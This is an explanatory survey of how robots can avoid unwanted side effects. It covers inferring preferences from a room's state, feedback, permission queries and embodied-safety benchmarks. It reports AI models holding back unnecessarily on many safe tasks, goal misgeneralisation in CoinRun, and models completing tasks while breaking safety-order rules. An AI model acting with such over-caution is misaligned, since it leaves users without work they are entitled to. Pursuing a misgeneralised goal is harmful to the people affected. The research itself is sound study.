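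Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on 30% of their trips across the office, while someone who did care would break it on 1%. After ten trips, the vase has about a 3% chance of being whole if the person doesn't care (0.7¹⁰) and a 90% chance if they do (0.99¹⁰). Finding it whole is therefore 32 times as likely if the person cares, and a robot that began with even odds should be 97% sure that they do. A calendar high on the wall would be undamaged either way, so its survival is no evidence of whether the person cares about it.

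Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It starts with a guess at the person's weights, w, and predicts how someone with those weights would act, assuming that they usually choose the better action but sometimes don't. It then considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state:

P(present state | w) = sum over possible pasts of P(past | w)

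The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise this probability and repeats the process. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the written one, using a constant λ to set the balance between them.

They compared the result with relative reachability, the penalty on making states harder to reach, in small gridworlds.

| Test | Written reward only | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
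| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Pick apples without being told to | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Keep the train running, as the reward asks | Passed | Passed if the penalty was weak | Passed |
| Keep the train running unasked | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Failed | Passed | Failed |

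Keeping the train running used up a battery that nobody could replace. A penalty on lost options counts that as damage. The inference method took the used battery and the still-running train as evidence that the person wanted the train to run. It also inferred that the person disliked batteries, because the same evidence fitted that about equally well.

The far-away vase shows the main weakness. The person had no reason to go near it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact, and broke it. The robot spared the vase when it didn't know where the person had started, because it then considered starting points from which a careless person would have hit the vase.

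The method also requires an estimate of how long people have been in the room. If the estimate is too long, the method still learns what to leave alone, but it underestimates how much people want other things done. For example, two apples in a basket after 100 time steps suggest that nobody cares much for apples. Similarly, a candy wrapper that has been on the office floor for a month might suggest that people don't mind it there.

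In these tests, the robot also had a perfect model of each gridworld and features the researchers had written by hand, both of which would be much harder to supply for a real office. Shah and colleagues point out a limitation that a better model wouldn't fix. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts this kind of evidence in the same mathematical form as several other kinds. It treats the state of a room as a choice people made among the states they could have left it in, just as they might choose between rewarding and punishing a robot. A robot could then use one calculation to combine what the room looks like with what people tell it.

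### Feedback, and moving the vase

Saisubramanian and colleagues had the agent plan its task before gathering feedback on its actions. The agent then trained a model to predict the penalty for actions nobody had judged, and used those predictions to plan again. In their main test, on a 15 × 15 grid, pushing a box incurred a penalty of 10 on one surface and 5 on another. The model used only two features of the state, the type of surface and whether the agent was pushing the box, so feedback about pushing the box over one square of rug applied to all rug squares.

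They compared several kinds of simulated human feedback:

- The agent asks about random actions, and the person gives the exact penalty or simply approves or disapproves.
- The person watches the agent work, stops it when it does something unacceptable and shows it a better action.
- The person demonstrates the whole task, and the agent assumes that it was wrong wherever its own plan differs.

Corrections required the least feedback, but the person has to watch the agent constantly to make them. Random questions with exact penalties reduced the damage considerably after 500 answers, as did strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action. However, few people could put an exact figure on the harm from a random action. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contain no information about places the person didn't go.

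The agent also needs a limit on how much delay it may accept to avoid damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the minimum delay required by comparing the best plan overall with the best plan that contains no harmful action. In the example office, the minimum is six seconds, because the detour takes that much longer than the straight route.

Their other approach changes the room instead of the agent. A person watches a few runs, sees what the agent is likely to damage, and chooses from a list of changes, such as putting a protective sheet over the rug or moving the vase into a corner. In one experiment with 24 possible changes, the simulated person needed to see at most five runs to find a change that prevented the damage. This worked even though the agent had no feature for the rug. Learning from feedback failed in the same test. Changing the room can also help when the rug covers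 the whole floor and no route avoids it.

For a robot that does the same job every day, moving the vase may be the most sensible solution. This is less practical when tasks vary, because a change that suits one task might get in the way of another. The person also has to recognise the damage, which is hard when the robot has only reordered some papers.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) continues this work with an agent that adapts how it asks for feedback, both explicit and implicit. The paper reports that the agent efficiently reduced side effects in four simulated settings, including side effects it could not avoid entirely.

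### Choosing what to ask

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe an agent that works out which questions are worth asking the user. The agent sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission.

To find the relevant features, the agent first plans as if it had permission to change all the unknown ones, and notes which ones the plan would change. It then forbids some of those changes and plans again, repeating this until the plans would change no new features. A feature that none of these plans would change isn't worth asking about.

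In the version of the office where the robot can go through the vase in 4 seconds, push a chair aside in 10, or go the long way round in 30, these plans score 9.6, 9 and 7. Even if the office has 1,500 features, only the vase and the chair are relevant, so the robot needs to ask at most two questions.

If the robot can ask only one question, it chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of another. If the robot asks about the vase, it could miss the chance to push the chair aside and lose 9 − 7 = 2. If it asks about the chair, it could miss permission to break the vase and lose 9.6 − 7 = 2.6. So it asks whether it may break the vase.

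That is a strange question to ask, because the calculation leaves out how likely the owner is to give each answer. If the owner has a 2% chance of agreeing to a broken vase and a 90% chance of agreeing to a moved chair, asking about the vase gains 0.05 on average and asking about the chair gains 1.8. A robot with some idea of what people usually mind would ask about the chair.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 office with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. The method always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, with less computation. A simpler method that built the question one carpet at a time found questions nearly as good when few carpets were relevant. The gap between the two methods was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

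This version assumed that the robot already had a safe plan and wanted a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) dropped that assumption. The robot asks questions until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose there are two routes. Both require moving the chair, but one also crosses the rug and the other also requires moving a lamp. If the owner has a 50% chance of allowing the robot to move the chair and a 60% chance of allowing each of the other two actions, asking about the chair first takes 1.7 questions on average. If the robot instead starts with the rug because permission is more likely, and asks about the lamp next if the owner refuses, it needs 2.24.

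### What each method would protect

The five things at risk in the example office show how much the methods depend on circumstances.

| At risk | Inferred from the written reward | Inferred from the state of the room | Learned from corrections | Protected until the owner agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the path | If the test room had no vase | If people often walk past it | After a correction | Yes |
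| Clean rug | If the test room had a bare floor | If a careless person would have dirtied it by now | After a correction on any rug | Yes |
| Phone on the floor | If the test room had no phone | Hardly, if it fell today | After a correction | Yes |
| Order of the papers | Only with a feature for order | Strongly, with a feature for order | If someone notices | Only with a feature for order |
| Door left open | If the test room had no door | Weakly, since it may have been forgotten | Until the reason changes | Yes |

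The papers are a good case for learning from the state of the room. Twenty sheets have about a 1 in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ chance of falling into date order by accident, so date order is overwhelming evidence that somebody sorted them. But the robot can recognize the sorting only if it has a feature for the order that person chose.

Corrections prevent damage only if the owner intervenes in time. Otherwise, the robot breaks a vase before it learns that the owner minds. Asking permission first avoids this and protects everything the robot has a feature for, but the owner has to answer questions about harmless changes too. A robot could combine the methods by using the state of the room to guess what the owner would mind and asking only about doubtful cases, such as the phone and the door.

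### Evidence that fits more than one preference

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we can't derive this assumption from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into behaviour. The robot sees only the behaviour, p(R).

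Suppose the owner walks round the vase every morning. They may want it whole and plan sensibly. They may want it broken but plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what would achieve their goal. Or they may have no preferences and simply walk that way. All three explanations predict the same steps. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes the robot can already predict everything the owner will do. Every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with some planner. Whatever the robot does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

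Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The explanation with no preferences needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. They argue that a realistic explanation will be longer because it also has to separate what the person wants from their mistakes. The explanation in which the person wants the opposite and plans backwards is about as long as the realistic one, because it only reverses two signs. This part of the argument is less formal, as program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that makes the right explanation the shortest.

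They conclude that a robot needs what they call normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can justify. The methods above already contain some. Shah and colleagues assume that people usually choose better actions over worse ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers usually write rewards that work. Almost anyone would accept these assumptions for an owner who walks round a vase. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. So the proof rules out learning values from behaviour with no assumptions, but it is a weak reason to doubt that a robot could learn to spare the vase.

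The choice of assumption matters more when people make systematic mistakes. If the owner trips over the vase in the dark, a robot that assumes they knew it was there will conclude that they don't care about it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a method that infers a person's beliefs and biases along with their preferences. From only a few actions, the method often can't identify a single set of preferences, but it can still estimate how plausible each explanation is.

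A missing feature is a more ordinary obstacle. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the information the agent could use, feedback worked much less well. Pushing the box was sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless, and the agent could not tell the cases apart, so more answers would only have repeated the contradiction.

A learner can also have the right features and still learn the wrong goal. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something that coincided with the intended goal during training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Similarly, a robot that has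 only seen vases on desks might learn to leave things on desks alone, and then knock over a vase on the floor.

Testing in familiar rooms would not reveal this, because both goals produce the same behaviour there. A robot would be safer if it treated both goals as possible until evidence distinguished them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in another version of Lavaland, where two sensors had always agreed during training. On the new map, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Because the robot's set of possible rewards allowed for either sensor being right, it went to a target on which both agreed. An agent trained in the usual way ends up with a single policy and no record of the alternatives.

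### When caution leaves the job undone

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will sometimes do nothing. If a new mat covers the only way across the office, for example, the robot will stay where it is. Crossing the mat to deliver the box would earn 9.6 points, but would do 10 points of damage if the mat is valuable.

| Plan | Score if the mat doesn't matter | Score if it does | Worst score | Largest regret |
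|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the mat | 9.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |

A robot that plans for the worst score stays put, giving up a delivery worth 9.6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4. A robot that minimises its largest regret crosses the mat unless the damage could be worth more than 19.2. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that, in simulated tests, minimising regret came much closer than worst-case planning to the best result under the user's true reward.

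Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that a robot can satisfy every rule about side effects by never moving, which they call "trivially safe". They therefore count a plan as safe only if it also reaches the goal. If no such plan exists, the robot has to tell the user that it can't do the job safely, which is more useful than standing still without explanation.

How much delay or risk an agent should accept depends on the user's tolerance, so *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) concludes that the agent needs feedback from the user to decide. For the mat, asking a question takes five seconds and carries a penalty of only 0.5. If the damage could carry a penalty of 50, asking is far better than either crossing without permission or giving up.

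When nobody is there to ask, the robot must estimate how likely the mat is to matter, and these methods give it little evidence. The mat was not in the test room, it arrived too recently for its condition to show what people want, and nobody has ever corrected the robot for stepping on one. A person would walk across it because they would recognize it as a doormat.

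## How well current AI models judge what matters in a scene

A large pretrained model would probably recognise the doormat as well. Given a photograph of the office and a plan to cross the mat, it can judge whether anyone is likely to mind, even though nobody has assigned that mat a value. A robot with access to such a model can ask for a judgement when a plan depends on one, so it doesn't need every value stored in advance.

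### Values on request

The counting argument doesn't rule out a pretrained model as a value map, because the model has a fixed size but can judge any state described to it. A person would need about 130 days to judge every pair of the office's 1,500 features, but a robot about to put the phone beside the vase needs a judgement only on that pair. When the robot asks the model about the open door, it can also mention recent events, such as the delivery's arrival.

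A robot can ask the model a general question, such as what its plan might damage that somebody would miss. VoxPoser's robot arm avoided a vase because the user had mentioned it. If the model answers the general question well, nobody has to think of the vase beforehand.

Common sense doesn't include one owner's habits, but a model can learn these from a few examples. *TidyBot* (2023), by Jimmy Wu and colleagues, describes a robot that tidies a room the way its user likes. The user might say that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the wardrobe. A language model infers the rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the wardrobe, and applies it to clothes the user never mentioned. The method chose the right place for 91% of new objects in a written benchmark, and the robot put away 85% of objects in real-world tests.

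A few examples can be enough because training has already given the model good information about which rules people use. By the formula from learning theory, a robot needed about 2,300 answers to choose among all the rules that weigh 20 general features. If a pretrained model can narrow the choice to 20 plausible rules, one of which is right, the formula gives about 150. At ten seconds per answer, the owner spends 25 minutes instead of six hours.

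TidyBot's task was to learn where things belong. Much of the recent testing of models for robots concerns physical danger instead.

### Six ways to respond to a hazard

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests. It gave 16 models up to 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. In 1,092 of the tasks, the model sees a single image. In the other 540, it sees two to eight frames from a longer job, ending when the robot has to decide what to do next. The model reads the instruction, looks at the pictures and chooses one of six responses. The last two responses in the table apply only to the longer jobs.

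| Response | When it is correct | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Carry the box across a clear floor |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | Block the fire exit with the box |
| Clarify | The robot needs more information first | "Throw out the papers" when there are two stacks |
| Constrain | The task is acceptable with precautions | Carry the vase past a laptop, upright and at a distance |
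| Recover | Something has gone wrong, but the robot can fix it | The box has tipped against the desk without breaking anything |
| Escalate | Only a person can make the situation safe | Water from the vase has reached a power socket |

The model also has to name the risk and propose the next action. It must supply a question if it chooses to clarify, or list the precautions if it chooses to constrain. Scoring has three stages and stops if the response fails one. First, the response has to match the reference answer. Another model, GPT-5, then judges whether the explanation identifies the real risk. Finally, GPT-5 judges whether the proposed action and any question or precautions would work. A decision counts as fully correct only if it passes every stage that applies.

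| Share of tasks passed | Claude Opus 5.5, one image | GPT-6 Astra, one image | Claude Opus 5.5, several frames | GPT-6 Astra, several frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right response | 72.6% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Right risk as well | 69.6% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Fully correct | 56.1% | 55.8% | 61.5% | 57.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on both kinds of task, although it led GPT-6 Astra by only about three tasks on single images. Both models lost most of their marks by choosing the wrong response. When they chose the right response for a single image, they misidentified the risk only about 4% of the time. They failed to work out what to do about the risk in nearly a fifth of the remaining answers.

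Tasks that called for precautions were the hardest single-image tasks for both models. Claude Opus 5.5 got 45.9% of them fully right and GPT-6 Astra got 43.2%. This is discouraging for the office robot, because delivering a box without breaking the vase is one such task.

The pass mark for precautions was also low, since a response had to cover only half of those in the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer for carrying the vase lists keeping it upright, moving slowly, staying away from the laptop and watching for cables. A response with only the first two would pass, even if the robot then spilled water on the laptop.

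Doubtful reference answers explain only a small part of the errors. Three experts relabelled 320 of the tasks without seeing the reference answers, and their majority choice matched the reference in 94.0% of the single-image tasks and 91.7% of the others. GPT-5's verdicts agreed with human judges' verdicts about 93% of the time. OpenAI's models also helped to make the test, as GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios and GPT-6 Astra helped to check the labels. That could have favoured OpenAI's models, but Claude Opus 5.5, which had no part in making or scoring the test, still came first.

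### Caution where none was needed

On single images, the leading models almost never agreed to a harmful goal. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the 278 in the test and GPT-6 Astra accepted one. They also seldom went straight ahead when they should have refused, asked a question or taken precautions. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.6% of such cases and GPT-6 Astra in 6.5%.

They were much worse at recognising that nothing was wrong. In the 264 single-image tasks where the robot should have proceeded, Claude Opus 5.5 chose another response 49.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41.7%. When the experts relabelled a sample of these tasks, they considered more than one response acceptable in only 4%, so most of this caution was unnecessary. On the longer jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 held back in 42.1% of safe cases and GPT-6 Astra in 26.3%.

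Such errors would be more noticeable in an office than in the test, where only a quarter of the single-image tasks were safe to carry out as they stood. If an owner gave a robot 100 tasks and 95 were safe, Claude Opus 5.5 would hold back unnecessarily about 47 times and GPT-6 Astra about 40 times, at their single-image error rates. Real errands may be easier to recognise as safe than the test tasks. The test's prompt also included an instruction to inspect the objects and their positions before answering, which may have made the models more likely to find something wrong.

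The harm from over-caution depends on how the robot responds. If it slows down near a vase that was never at risk, it loses a second or two. If it asks an unnecessary question, it interrupts the owner, and if it refuses, the box doesn't get moved. All of these count equally in the over-caution figures.

A low rate of over-caution doesn't by itself show that a model has good judgment. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, held back in only 1.9% of the safe single-image tasks, but it also went straight ahead in 64.7% of those that called for a refusal, a question or precautions. After Cui and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 further examples, it went straight ahead in only 7.0% of the tasks that called for caution, but it held back in 17.4% of the safe ones.

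On the longer jobs, the trained model no longer went ahead when it shouldn't, but it held back in 71.9% of safe cases, up from 47.4% before training. It also handed a person 55.6% of the problems it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1%. Designers face the same trade-off when they set the strength of an impact penalty.

### Danger and personal value

The hazards in this test are mostly physical, such as a blade pointing towards someone or liquid near electrical equipment. The test also includes fragile objects like the vase. But a model could do well on it and still be bad at noticing that somebody had sorted the papers, or that a cheap vase was a present.

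For some scenes, Cui and colleagues recorded a user's preference but withheld it from the models because it could give away the right precaution. That is sensible for testing unaided judgement, but an owner could tell a robot to keep papers in order, and the test doesn't show how well a model would weigh that request against its task.

The scenes are also artificial. The researchers used a video generator because staging accidents with real robots would be dangerous, and this let them include rare events. They rejected frames with motion blur or important objects hidden. A camera on a moving robot would often record such frames, so the models' scores may be somewhat better than they would be in a real room.

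A model can make some correct decisions from the instruction alone. A request to hurt someone, for example, is recognisable from the words. GPT-5.6 Sol made fully correct decisions in 50.3% of the single-image tasks when it had both the instruction and the picture, and in 32.3% when it had only the instruction. The pictures mattered more in the longer jobs, where its score fell from 57.4% to 22.2% without them.

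### Judging a scene and acting in it

Asking a model whether a picture contains a hazard prompts it to look for one, but a robot at work has to notice the hazard unprompted and then act on it. Other benchmarks cover different parts of this task.

The two ASIMOV benchmarks, published in 2025, test judgement. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) groups them with tests that mostly ask questions about images, videos or described situations. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also tests judgement, but models must watch a robot on video and give a warning in time. In the similarly named *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), models explore a simulated home and report what is dangerous.

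Two more benchmarks test how models act. *IS-Bench* (2025) covers household tasks in which a robot's own actions can create new hazards. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that are safe only if the robot performs the steps in the right order.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Best result for an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Judgement: warning of a robot's unsafe action | 28.4 out of 100 for timely warnings (InternVL3.5-8B) |
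| Yao and colleagues | Judgement while exploring: finding hazards | Found 29.9% of hazards, and 41.4% of its reports were correct (Seed-2.0-Pro) |
| *IS-Bench* | Action: avoiding hazards during a task | Under 40% of tasks completed safely, as of 2025 |
| Yang and colleagues | Action: doing things in a safe order | 40% of tasks completed safely (GPT-5.4) |

The low score for warnings is largely due to timing. A warning earned full marks if it came after the robot had visibly begun a dangerous movement and at least 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, gave a warning in almost every video, but in 53.9% of them the warning came before the dangerous movement had begun. Every video contained a hazard, so a model that always gave a warning would have had a perfect detection rate. The commercial models in this comparison, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored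 even lower, but newer versions have since replaced both.

When models had to look for hazards, they usually erred the other way and overlooked them. Yao and colleagues placed between one and five hazards in each simulated room, such as a coffee pot on the edge of a refrigerator or kitchen knives within a child's reach. A person who tried 50 of the tasks found 98% of the hazards in them, while GPT-5.5 found 31.2% of those in the full test. The same model had been too cautious in Cui and colleagues' single-image tests, where it held back in 52.7% of the safe tasks.

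Poor exploration was part of the problem. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and walked very little, so it didn't see much of the room. Training helped. After Yao and colleagues trained a small model on examples of good inspections, it found 37.1% of the hazards, up from 11.6%, and 58.3% of its reports were correct, up from 47.2%. The office robot could have the same difficulty when it asks the general question of what its plan might damage, because the answer can include only what the camera has seen and the model has noticed.

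Acting safely requires the right order as well. Suppose the vase is standing on the stack of papers and the owner asks for the papers. Lifting the vase off and picking up the papers are each harmless on their own, but the vase may fall if the robot picks up the papers first. *SafeRelBench* gives each risky action a rule specifying what the robot must do beforehand. GPT-5.4 finished 73% of the tasks in which one object rested on, contained or stood near another, but it finished only 40% of them safely. It therefore broke a safety rule in about 45% of the tasks it finished, although its prompt had told it to place special emphasis on safety.

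Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to the relations between objects, because GPT-5.4 safely finished 65% of the comparison tasks that lacked them. But the relations can't be the whole explanation, because in one group of those comparison tasks the model finished 86% but only 3% safely. The researchers also added specific safety advice to the prompt for tasks in which one object rested on another. This made some models safer, but a model that took more precautions sometimes finished fewer tasks.

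### Whether understanding is enough

Some AI researchers argue that pretrained models have already overcome the main obstacle to giving a machine human values. Nobody has written those values as a formula, but a language model has learned how people talk about what they want. Developers therefore only have to direct the model to a concept it already has, either by describing a goal in ordinary words or by training it on examples of people's judgements. Children learn what adults mind in much the same way. On this view, an owner could tell the robot to do what they mean and to check with them before doing anything serious, then correct its mistakes.

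Critics reply that a model can have a concept without acting on it. It might explain why the owner would miss the vase, yet still break it if its training had rewarded only fast deliveries. They also point out that a model learns what people say they value, which may differ from what they want. An answer about a person's values is harder to check than whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking any, because nobody can look inside the person's mind.

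The second objection is fairly weak for the office, because an owner who says they would mind a broken vase is almost certainly telling the truth. A more serious concern is that a model may know what matters and still not act on it.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues measured the gap by using the same model in two roles. They added hazards to simulated kitchens, for example by leaving a phone in the sink where a robot was about to wash a knife. In one role, the model judged whether the scene contained a hazard. In the other, it had to choose a next action for the robot that dealt with the hazard before the robot continued its task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. The table shows its results when it also received an accurate written description of the objects in view.

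| Hazard | Recognised | Dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 100% |
| Misuse of an appliance | 100% | 92.9% |
| Food spoilage | 100% | 91.7% |
| Damage to property | 85.7% | 35.7% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 92.9% | 28.6% |
| Falls and trips | 76.5% | 11.8% |
| Average | 92.5% | 60.1% |

Damage to property, the category closest to the vase and the phone, has one of the largest gaps. The researchers tested this model on only 100 examples, so the figures for individual hazards are rough, but the other ten models showed the same overall pattern on the full set. With pictures alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 52.5% of the hazards and dealt with 33.1%, so poor perception lowered both scores.

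Choosing the one action that removes a hazard is harder than saying that the hazard exists, and the model also had to keep track of a task, so these results don't show that it identified a hazard and gave it no weight. The researchers did make the second role easier in one respect by supplying the correct sequence of earlier actions, so the robot's previous mistakes couldn't affect the result. When they assigned recognition and action to separate agents, the results improved only slightly.

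A separate check can do more if it directs the model's attention to the right part of the scene. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heating food in a microwave, which is dangerous if the bowl is metal. The paper reports that models may overlook metal cutlery on a plate or treat a microwave as a hazard whatever is inside. Writing a rule for each combination of objects and actions would be impractical in a crowded room, for the same reason that a value map can't have a separate entry for every state.

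Their system has the model draw boxes round the things the robot will handle, then round anything nearby that could make the task dangerous, before deciding whether the plan is safe. The researchers trained it partly on pairs of pictures that differed only in the hazard, such as a metal bowl and a safe replacement, so that it would learn not to object to microwaves in general. This reduced both false alarms and missed risks, and adding the check to robot planners improved their rate of safe success on *IS-Bench* by 16%. The training covered 33 safety principles drawn from workplace standards and earlier research on robot safety. A check like this might stop the office robot from standing the vase beside a laptop, but would be unlikely to stop it from shuffling the papers, since that poses little danger.
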